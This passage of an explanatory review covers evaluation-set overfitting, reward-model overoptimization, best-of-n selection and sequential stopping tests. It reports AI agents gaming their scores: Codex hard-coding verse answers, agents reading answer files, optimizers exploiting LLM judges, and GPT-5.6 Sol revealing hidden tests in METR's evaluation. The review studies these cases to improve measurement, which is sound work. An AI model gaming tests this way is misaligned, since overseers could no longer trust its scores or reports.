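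*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews both studies and the explanations that followed. One explanation is that competing models make very similar predictions, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer distinct candidates. Another is that an attack on the test set gains less when each item has many possible answers. Blum and Hardt had already suggested a third, that a researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model scores well above the old best is in effect running the Ladder.

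The 2019 results concern people, who often had limits on how frequently they could submit, so the results may not apply to automated search. In 2025 Schneider and colleagues reanalysed a large collection of hyperparameter searches, which tune settings such as the learning rate. They found that overfitting to the validation data was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the chosen settings did worse than the defaults.

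### Research agents in 2026

AI research agents read every score and can run hundreds of experiments unattended, so they should be a hard case for reusing an evaluation set. MLE-bench tests them on past Kaggle competitions. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on an earlier agent in which choosing the final submission by its test score, instead of its validation score, raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. No real developer could choose this way. The figure also overstates the benefit of doing so, because the same test score both selects the submission and determines whether it earns a medal, so the winner's curse applies there too.

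The earlier agents designed their own validation splits and reported their own scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced this setup and found that performance peaked early in a run and then declined, a pattern other researchers had attributed to overfitting. To prevent this, they split the labelled data once, giving the agent 80% for training and reserving 10% for a search set and 10% for a selection set. A separate program computes all the scores, and the agent never sees the labels of the search and selection sets. With this protocol, their agent's average percentile on the competition leaderboards rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72. Without it, the average slipped from 56.8 to 56.3 over the same period.

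Hambardzumyan and colleagues then tested whether the agent was overfitting the search set. If it was, choosing the final submission by search score should have become steadily worse than choosing by the untouched selection set. The two methods performed almost equally well, and test performance kept rising under both. They conclude that lucky splits and faulty scoring code had caused most of the earlier decline. This fits the winner's curse, which is worse when candidates are scored on different items. They add that true overfitting may still appear once agents have more computing power.

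Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, ran six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, three times each, with 100 experiments per run. They measured improvements as a fraction of each task's full scale. The agents' mean improvements on the test data ranged from 0.13 to 0.19, and the mean gaps between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045. For any one agent, the gap was between about an eighth and three tenths of the improvement. The gap is an absolute difference, so runs that improved more on the test data than on validation also add to it. The average amount by which validation overstated the improvement therefore can't be larger than these gaps and may be much smaller. Agents with larger gaps on a task did not do measurably worse on it.

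### Two agents in the same loop

A third study, *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026), gave agents a much easier way to cheat. The task was to write a program that identifies which verses of the Quran appear in an imperfect speech transcript and divides the text between them. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each received the same 258 recordings, an empty file and instructions to change the code, measure the error, and keep the change if the error fell. Each agent had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour. The paper's first study had no held-out set, and the scoring program printed the correct verse numbers after each mistake.

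Both agents reached the same general algorithm. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and declined to write special cases for single recordings. Codex ran between 16 and 30 experiments and hard-coded 19 to 41 verse numbers into each final program, in one case by mapping a single garbled transcript to its answer. Codex's error was about a tenth of Claude's, and most of that advantage appeared after the thirteenth experiment.

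For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues hid 107 recordings from both agents and told them so. They also stopped printing correct answers, and they isolated the runs from each other after a Codex run had read another agent's unfinished work through a shared code repository. Codex no longer wrote in any verse numbers.

| Mean error (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
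| Study 2, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Study 2, hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Study 2, hidden recordings, verse detection and splitting only | 0.121 | 0.085 |

The last two rows differ because the full score also penalises failing to reject speech that isn't recitation. The hidden set had only two such recordings, and one Codex run got one of them wrong, which added 0.5 to its error. On the main task, Codex again drove the visible error much lower, but its programs still did better than Claude's on the hidden recordings, so stopping early did not help Claude there. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected the opposite, and describe the extra optimization as "wasted effort, not poison".

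The paper concludes that "one paragraph of disclosure" ended the memorization, which is too strong a claim. The researchers changed four things at once, as they acknowledge elsewhere, and withholding the correct answers removed the information Codex had been copying. Three runs per agent on one task also provide little evidence of how either agent behaves in general.

An evaluation set can become less useful with repeated use even when the agent writes it itself. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked coding agents to write programs that play games and to decide when they had finished. In 65 of 91 sessions on one game, the final check used only layouts the agent had already tried. Huang and Xiao then paused some sessions and continued each in two copies, one with the old test layouts and one with fresh layouts. For Claude Fable 5, fresh layouts raised the finished program's success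 rate by 12.4 points on average (95% interval 4.6 to 20.1), and the copy with fresh layouts did better in all nine completed pairs, out of twelve started. Two other models showed no clear effect. One was already mostly at the top of the scale, and the other made little use of the layouts.

### Why agents may overfit less than feared

Bertran and colleagues propose that successful strategies have short descriptions. An agent may read hundreds of scores, but its final output is mostly a list of familiar choices, such as a network architecture, an optimizer and a batch size. If a few words are enough to convey that list to a competent person who has never seen the selection set, the list can't contain much information about individual items in the set. The counting argument then applies to those few words, no matter how long the search was.

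They tested this in June 2026 with agents built on Claude Opus and eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. An *explorer* searched for good models using validation scores. Another agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh *reproducer* received the prompt and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. At 38 of the 41 points where the explorer found a new best model, the reproducer matched it to within 5%. With an empty prompt, reproducers did only as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts carried useful information. In one language-modelling run with about 30 non-standard choices, 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply with 8.

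In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model beat the best so far, a one-bit variant of the Ladder. On all eight tasks, it did as well as the explorer with full scores, or slightly better. One-bit feedback also gives a useful bound on the gap between a model's validation score and its true performance. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation items, there are about 14 million possible records of the feedback leading up to the seventh improvement. The first improved model's validation score is then within 2.4 points of its true performance and the seventh's is within 4.7 points, at 95% confidence for all seven together. A sharper calculation for classification roughly halves the widths in favourable cases, and the gaps that Bertran and colleagues observed, between 0 and 1.9 points, were inside the resulting intervals.

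The theory also predicts that gains from memorizing validation items should be lost under compression. To check, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation data and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. Codex's verse numbers would presumably be lost in the same way, since 41 of them don't fit into 32 tokens even at one token each.

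The one-bit result is proven, but the case for short prompts is mainly empirical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token message and 5,000 items, the formal bound is about 20 points, and it covers the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. Also, if a language model was trained on the validation data, no limit on the prompt can remove the information it gained. Bertran and colleagues cite the explorers' gradual progress as evidence against such exposure, but say that only newly collected data would test for it directly.

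The induced overfitting was also crude, since many of the explorers trained on the validation items. A search that gains one point from a long series of slightly lucky choices would be much harder to catch. At 90% accuracy, a 5% relative tolerance is 4.5 points, so a reproducer could lose that whole gain and still count as a match.

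## How continued optimization exploits errors in the score

The winner's curse and adaptive overfitting both weaken as the selection set grows, because both arise from which items happen to be in it. A larger set doesn't help when the score rewards the wrong thing. With the script that accepts any answer containing the right number, adding items only gives a more precise estimate of how often a list of fifty numbers includes the right one.

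A longer search makes the problem worse because each new candidate is another chance to find something the script scores too highly. True performance often improves at first, because many changes that raise the score also make the answers better. Later gains in the score come increasingly from the script's errors, and true performance may start to fall. Continuing to optimize a proxy after true performance starts to fall is called *overoptimization*.

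### Which errors do damage

An error that is the same for every candidate does not affect which one the developer chooses. If the script added five points to every score, the ranking would not change. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes such a proxy as R + c, where R is the true reward (a numerical measure of true performance) and c is a constant. The candidate with the highest R + c also has the highest R, however many candidates the developer compares. A constant error does matter when the developer compares the score with a fixed threshold, because a model with a true accuracy of 70% would appear to have 75%. For choosing between candidates, the dangerous errors are those that are largest where the score is highest.

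Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four variants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies these variants to *reward models*, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is the true reward X plus unrelated noise Z, so choosing a high proxy score partly means choosing a high Z. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings an average of

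Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true reward. This is the shrinkage factor B again. Here, though, Z can be a permanent fault, such as the extra credit a reward model always gives to a certain phrase, and new test items will not average it away. The developer gains less than the score suggests, but true reward keeps rising along with the proxy. The *causal* variant has much the same effect. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

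In the *extremal* variant, continued optimization can turn gains into losses. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, but beyond the lengths in that data, extra text makes an answer worse. The model will probably still score longer answers higher. Optimization moves towards such answers, so the error grows as optimization continues. In the *adversarial* variant, the system being optimized manipulates the measurement. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

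### A reward model in place of people

Researchers need the true reward of many answers to observe overoptimization, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

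Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy score in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score, which is peak stopping applied to answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases, they measured the amount of optimization by the *KL divergence* between the optimized model and the starting model. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become, averaged over the optimized model's answers.

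With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the proxy and the method. To find the peak, set the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β log d − β, which gives:

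| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / 4β | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 2 times the peak distance | 2.72 times the peak distance |

A developer who sees only the proxy can't locate either peak, because estimating α and β requires gold scores. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, but the scores rose roughly linearly with d, at about the same rate before and after the gold score peaked. A developer who keeps the candidate with the highest proxy score will therefore choose the most overoptimized one.

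### How far best-of-n goes

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from n alone. Rank all the answers the starting model might give by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of n has the density n × u^(n−1), so it is that many times more probable than before. The average of the logarithm is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u), and the average of log u for the best of n is −1/n. Hence

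KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This assumes that no two answers tie. With ties, the formula is an upper bound.

For n = 1,000 the formula gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d is 2.43. Raising n to 60,000 increases d only to 3.16. If, for illustration, α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or about 150 samples. With 60,000 samples, it has lost a third of the peak gain, and losing all of it would take some 24 million samples. The number of samples required thus limits the damage from best-of-n. Reinforcement learning lacks this limit. In these experiments KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps, and a long run could raise it much further.

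Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at nearly the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given KL, so it acted like stopping earlier. They suspected this result depended on their training settings. They also warned against using KL to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain.

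They also work out what would happen if a developer trained a new reward model at intervals on fresh answers. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k with the same coefficients, the total is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Setting the slope to zero again puts the peak k times as far out and k times as high. This scaling can't hold for large k, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail over very short distances. Still, the result suggests why replacing the proxy may help more than stopping at the right moment.

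A weakness of the design is that the "truth" is itself a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies. The measured overoptimization would not include the effects of any fault they share, or of any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

### When more selection helps and when it hurts

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain the rise and fall without fitting a curve. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at position u in the proxy's ranking. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

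f(n) = ∫ r(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, over u from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight n × u^(n−1) piles up near u = 1. With 100 samples, half of the selected answers come from the top 0.7% of the ranking. What happens at large n therefore depends on whether true reward rises or falls among the very highest proxy scores. If r(u) turns at most once, f(n) can take four shapes:

| True reward near the lowest proxy scores | True reward near the highest proxy scores | Effect of more selection |
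|---|---|---|
| Rises with the proxy | Rises | Steady improvement |
| Rises | Falls | Improvement, then decline ("reward hacking") |
| Falls | Rises | Decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") |
| Falls | Falls | Steady decline |

Khalaf and colleagues claim this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If r(u) = 0.343u − 0.625u² + 0.333u³, true reward rises, falls and rises again along the ranking. The expected true reward given by the integral then rises until n = 2, falls until n = 8 and rises again, although the table predicts steady improvement.

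Wahi gives a small example that anyone can check by hand. A model has five possible answers. Half of its samples are a worthless answer, 30% are an answer worth 0.5 and 16% are the best answer, worth 0.9. The remaining two are rare and poor: one makes up 3.5% of samples and is worth 0.4, and the other makes up 0.5% and is worth 0.1. The proxy ranks the first three correctly but puts the two rare ones on top. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

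| Samples n | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Eight samples usually include the best answer but seldom the rarest one. With a hundred samples, the result is already worse than with no selection, even though the proxy score is nearly perfect.

Wahi's second proxy gives its highest score to the worthless answer that the model often gives. Choosing the higher-scoring of two samples therefore lowers true reward from 0.31 to 0.18 while raising the proxy score from 0.75 to 0.85. True reward rises over the lower half of this ranking, so the case belongs in the table's second row, but the peak lies below n = 1 and any selection lowers true reward. The KL divergence at two samples is at most 0.19, so staying close to the starting model offers little protection when the proxy's error involves something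 the model already does often.

### Choosing n with some true scores

If the developer can get true scores for a sample of answers, the best n can be calculated. Khalaf and colleagues call their procedure HedgeTune, and for best-of-n it works as follows:

1. Draw answers from the starting model and obtain both a proxy score and a true score for each.
2. Convert the proxy scores to positions in the ranking, which gives an estimate of r(u).
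3. Find the n at which the slope of f(n) is zero, by solving ∫ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, and round it.

The procedure also works for *soft best-of-n*, which picks one of the n answers with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A small λ makes the answers almost equally likely to be picked, and a large λ approaches ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune keeps n fixed and searches for the λ at which true reward and ranking position are uncorrelated among the selected answers.

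Khalaf and colleagues tested a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where they had reversed the relationship. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned soft version of best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than the ordinary version. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on preference labels, in some cases after deliberately making a quarter of the labels noisy. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. When selecting by the proxy only lowered true reward, the best setting was no selection.

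True scores are hard to obtain. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once with a stronger judge or a more expensive reward model, but this finds the best n according to that model's scores, which also contain errors. The sample must also be large because the outcome depends on the top-ranked answers. At n = 100, half of the selections come from the top 0.7% of the ranking, which contains only seven of 1,000 answers with true scores. A developer without true scores can only limit the search in advance.

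### Best-of-n experiments in 2026

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried to repair the score instead of limiting n. They reasoned that a reward model is least reliable on unusual answers. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers, so that it would make large errors on unusual ones, and subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward. A small Llama model answered each question up to 512 times, and the true reward was whether the chosen answer was correct. The table shows accuracy in percent at the best number of samples and then at 512.

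| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline. Accuracy still fell from 82.6% to 81.1% with more samples, although Yu and colleagues write that it improves steadily. The second network was trained only on GSM8K questions. On the two harder sets, choosing the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so using the reward model lowered accuracy there. Finding the best number of samples, n, in each row required the answer key, so a developer choosing n by the reward model's scores could not have counted on the higher figure.

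The decline can be much weaker when the errors are less one-sided. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed N short movements, and a simulator predicted each outcome and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers introduced known errors into the simulator, either by adding noise of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

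Across all 60 tasks, selecting from more proposals still helped. The robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely with one proposal and 47.0% with 75. An accurate simulator would have raised the rate with 75 proposals to 49.8%, so simulator errors removed about half of the possible gain. Safe completion declined only in particular tasks. In one group of tasks where the robot worked near a person, it fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect strongly, so the winner's curse applies to the examples too. With 50 episodes at each setting, a fall from 41 successes to 35 could easily be due to chance.

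The count of mistaken decisions is better evidence. It covers states in which all 75 proposals were on record. In each state, a rule kept only the movements the noisy simulator predicted to be safe, then chose the one with the most progress. The rule picked an unsafe movement 95 times when it could choose among the first five proposals, and 161 times when it could choose among all 75. The simulator had predicted every one of these unsafe movements to be safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have caught them.

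Softer selection raised safe completion by about four points under each of the two arm errors and by about one point with noisy positions. The best softness differed between errors. The true benefit is probably smaller than these figures, because Khattar and colleagues report the best results from the same episodes they used to compare settings.

### Flaws that the optimizer finds by itself

Prompt search can exploit a score in ways that are easier to read. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that repeatedly rewrote prompts for tasks such as checking contracts. A language model judged whether the contract checker's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimizer settled on a prompt that made the checker surround every explanation with stock phrases full of words the judge favored. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%,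 but the checker's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change. Testing on new contracts would not have exposed this, because the same judge would have accepted the same phrases.

Another optimizer was meant to bring a judge's ratings of software, from 1 to 5, closer to those of human experts. It replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the evaluation code couldn't read, and the code silently recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer on average to the experts' ratings than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the broken prompt.

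Some agents also found files that contained the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract questions, while the same agent scored 68.1% without access to any files. Wahi noticed because the expected answer to one question was nonsensical. It marked a full stop as a fatal violation, a conclusion no one would reach by reading the contract honestly.

Wahi also tried to improve the software judge by rewriting its scoring guide. After four rounds, the judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings was no higher than the original 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with no change to the guide, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

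This is one engineer's account of his own systems, based mostly on single runs on sets of 9 to 100 cases. It shows that such exploits occur in working systems, but it can't show how often.

### When the best result is the exploited one

The evaluation organisation METR (2026) observed the adversarial variant in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

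| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Taken at face value, the runs would have put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of every earlier model. The standard method puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considers none of the three figures robust. METR doubts that the model is far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

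The test suite also adds uncertainty. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so any estimate far above 16 hours is an extrapolation. More long tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle how to count the cheating attempts. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures could make the 11.3-hour estimate too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

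## Statistical tests that say when the evidence is sufficient

The tests in this section assume that the score is sound, so the only uncertainty comes from the sample of test items. They also assume a single candidate that stays the same during testing, as Wald's ordnance did. The developer scores the candidate one item at a time and wants to stop as soon as the results are convincing.

### Repeated looks at the same data

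The obvious procedure is to run an ordinary significance test after each batch of items, always at the 5% level, and to stop at the first significant result. A single test at that level gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is nothing to find, but several tests give several chances. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the overall false-positive rate when two treatments are equally good and the looks are equally spaced:

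| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one significant result | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

If a test at the 5% significance level is repeated as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false positive reaches 100% with unlimited looks. Five independent tests would give a 23% chance, and ten would give 40%. The chances for five or ten looks at accumulating data are lower because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones.

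Many of the cancer researchers Pocock was writing for worked roughly this way. In a survey of 40 trials, investigators had analysed results during the trial in 33. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it.

*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that repeated looks at the data also raise a study's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. The developer can keep looking early but needs to require stronger evidence before stopping.

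### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test compares two specific hypotheses, for example that a model's true accuracy is 65%, which is not good enough, or 75%, which is. The developer might accept a 5% chance of passing a 65% model (the false-positive rate, α) and a 20% chance of failing a 75% model (the miss rate, β, equivalent to 80% power).

After n items with s correct answers, the *likelihood ratio* is the probability of those results at 75% divided by their probability at 65%:

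Λ = (0.75/0.65)^s × (0.25/0.35)^(n−s).

Each correct answer multiplies Λ by 1.154 and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.714. The developer keeps testing until Λ reaches one of two boundaries. The model passes if Λ rises to the upper boundary A and fails if Λ falls to the lower boundary B.

The boundaries follow from a short argument. Take all the sequences of results that end at the upper boundary. Each of them is at least A times as probable at 75% as at 65%, so the same is true of their total probability. That total is 1 − β at 75% and α at 65%, which gives

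1 − β ≥ A × α, or A ≤ (1 − β)/α.

Applying the same reasoning to sequences that end at the lower boundary gives β ≤ B × (1 − α), or B ≥ β/(1 − α). Wald set both boundaries at these limits. Here A is 0.80/0.05 = 16 and B is 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. The last item usually carries Λ slightly past a boundary, so the real error rates differ a little from the planned ones, but the false-positive rate can't exceed 1/16, or 6.25%.

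Logarithms turn the test's multiplications into sums, so its average length can be calculated from the average change per item. If the true accuracy is 75%, log Λ rises by an average of 0.75 × 0.143 − 0.25 × 0.336 = 0.0232 per item. It ends at log 16 = 2.77 in 80% of runs and at log 0.21 = −1.56 in the rest, for an average of 1.91. Dividing 1.91 by 0.0232 gives about 82 items. A conventional test with the same error rates needs 132 items every time.

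| True accuracy | Average number of items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 54 | 5% |
| 70% | 89 | 34% |
| 75% | 82 | 80% |

(The averages ignore the overshoot at the boundaries, which adds a few items.)

Wald's test is certain to end eventually, even if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* overstates the problem when it suggests that the test never became common in medicine because it would continue for ever in that case. A 70% model needs only 89 items on average, though more than a fifth of its runs would pass 132. A developer with a fixed budget therefore needs to cap the length, which changes the error rates slightly.

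### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

Trial organisers can't usually check the data after every patient, so statisticians developed *group-sequential* designs, which have a few planned looks. Pocock's design applies the ordinary significance test at every look, using the same stricter level each time. Five looks at the 1.58% level give an overall false-positive rate of 5%, as do ten looks at the 1.06% level.

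One of Pocock's examples is a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as if five looks at the data had been planned. At the last look, 31 of 59 patients on one combination had responded, compared with 23 of 67 on the other. This difference would have been significant in a single test, with a p-value of about 0.04, but it was not significant under the five-look rule. He describes it as "interesting but inconclusive".

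Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed another boundary in 1979, which is very strict early on and relaxes as data accumulate. With five looks, the result at look k must lie at least 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors from the null value, compared with 2.41 at every look for Pocock's boundary. The next table shows the score needed under each boundary to stop with a favourable result when a developer plans 200 items, looks after every 40, and wants to show that accuracy differs from 65%.

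| Items so far | Ordinary 5% test each time | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.8% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| 80 | 75.5% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| 120 | 73.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| 160 | 72.4% | 74.1% | 73.6% |
| 200 | 71.6% | 73.1% | 71.9% |

With the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the developer could stop after 40 items only if all 40 answers were correct, but the final threshold is almost as low as that of a single test on 200 items. Pocock's boundary makes early stopping much easier but has a higher final threshold. It suits a developer who expects a large improvement and pays a lot for each item.

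Both designs fix the number of looks in advance and assume roughly equal spacing. A later method, *alpha spending*, relaxes both requirements. The developer decides beforehand how much of the 5% can be used by the time any given fraction of the data has been collected. The developer can then time the looks freely, but still has to plan the total amount of data.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

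An *e-process* removes even that requirement. Imagine betting against the hypothesis that the model's true accuracy is at most 65%. The starting stake is $1, and each item multiplies the money by 1.154 if the answer is correct and by 0.714 if it is wrong. At exactly 65%, the average multiplier is

0.65 × 1.154 + 0.35 × 0.714 = 1,

so the bet is fair. At any lower accuracy it loses money on average. If the hypothesis is true, no strategy for when to leave the table can therefore give an expected payout above $1. A large sum is evidence that the hypothesis is false. These multipliers are those in Wald's test, so the money is the same likelihood ratio.

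In general, an e-process is a running quantity K that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 at every stopping time if the hypothesis is true. *Ville's inequality* then says that

P(K ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the developer stops when K first reaches 1/α, or at item N if K hasn't reached it by then. The expected value of K when the developer stops is at most 1. The runs that reached 1/α contribute at least 1/α times their probability to this expected value, and the other runs contribute at least 0. So (1/α) × P(reaching 1/α) ≤ 1, which is the inequality. It holds for every N, so it also holds without a limit on the number of items.

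For a 5% error rate, K must reach 20. Ville's inequality limits the chance that K ever reaches 20 by luck to 5%, however often the developer checks, whatever prompts her to check, and whether or not she had planned to stop there. If K is 12 when the items run out, she can write more items and continue from 12. A test with this property is *anytime-valid*. Wald's upper boundary could be 16 rather than 20 because his test also stops runs that fall to 0.21, and a few of those would later have recovered and reached the upper boundary by luck.

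The betting test can be checked after every item, but it requires more evidence than a single test of fixed length. In a single test planned for 100 items, 74 correct answers are enough to reject an accuracy of 65% at the 5% level. The betting test needs 77 correct if it first crosses its threshold at item 100. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) show in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that, for a likelihood ratio, the average number of items before crossing is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the KL divergence between the two hypotheses. For a 75% model, this is log 20 / 0.0232, or about 129 items. Wald's test averages 82 items but fails to pass a fifth of such models, whereas the betting test eventually passes all of them.

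The size of the bets affects the test's speed but not its validity. The multipliers above suit a true accuracy of 75%. For a 90% model, their product takes about 32 items on average to reach 20, while bets designed for 90% would take about 18. For a 68% model, the product shrinks in the long run even though the model is above the 65% level, because it grows only when true accuracy exceeds about 70.2%. Practical methods therefore adjust the bets as results come in, which is valid as long as the developer sets each bet before seeing the result it applies to.

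A developer who wants to estimate accuracy can run one such bet against each possible value. The values whose bets have not yet reached 1/α form a *confidence sequence*, an interval that is updated after each item. The probability that the true accuracy stays inside the interval throughout the test is at least 1 − α. An ordinary 95% interval has 95% coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance.

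### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Bayesian statisticians approach the problem differently. They begin with prior probabilities for the hypotheses and multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds. The developer can then set the bar by the costs of being wrong. As Polson and colleagues describe it, she should accept the better hypothesis when the likelihood ratio reaches

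(prior probability of the worse hypothesis × cost of a false positive) / (prior probability of the better hypothesis × cost of a miss).

If she gives the 75% hypothesis a prior probability of 20% and thinks a false positive five times as costly as a miss, the bar is (0.8 × 5)/(0.2 × 1) = 20. With even odds and equal costs it is only 1. (This is the rule for deciding now. Whether to buy another item first also depends on what the item costs.)

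Many Bayesians hold that the stopping rule is irrelevant to the inference. Suppose two developers each see 74 correct answers out of 100. One had planned to test exactly 100 items, while the other checked every ten items and stopped because the result had become significant. For both, the likelihood of any accuracy p is proportional to p^74 × (1 − p)^26, so with the same prior they reach the same posterior. These Bayesians argue that a developer's intentions are not evidence about the model. It seems odd that identical answers from an identical model should mean different things depending on what the developer would have done if the answers had been different.

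The objection to the second procedure is that it produces false positives much more often, which matters to anyone relying on its reports. Suppose the developer starts with a uniform prior on accuracy and the model's true accuracy is exactly 65%. The posterior probability that its accuracy is above 65% will fluctuate as she collects data, and if she continues long enough, it is certain to exceed 95% at some point. She can then stop and report strong evidence that the accuracy is above 65%, even though it isn't.

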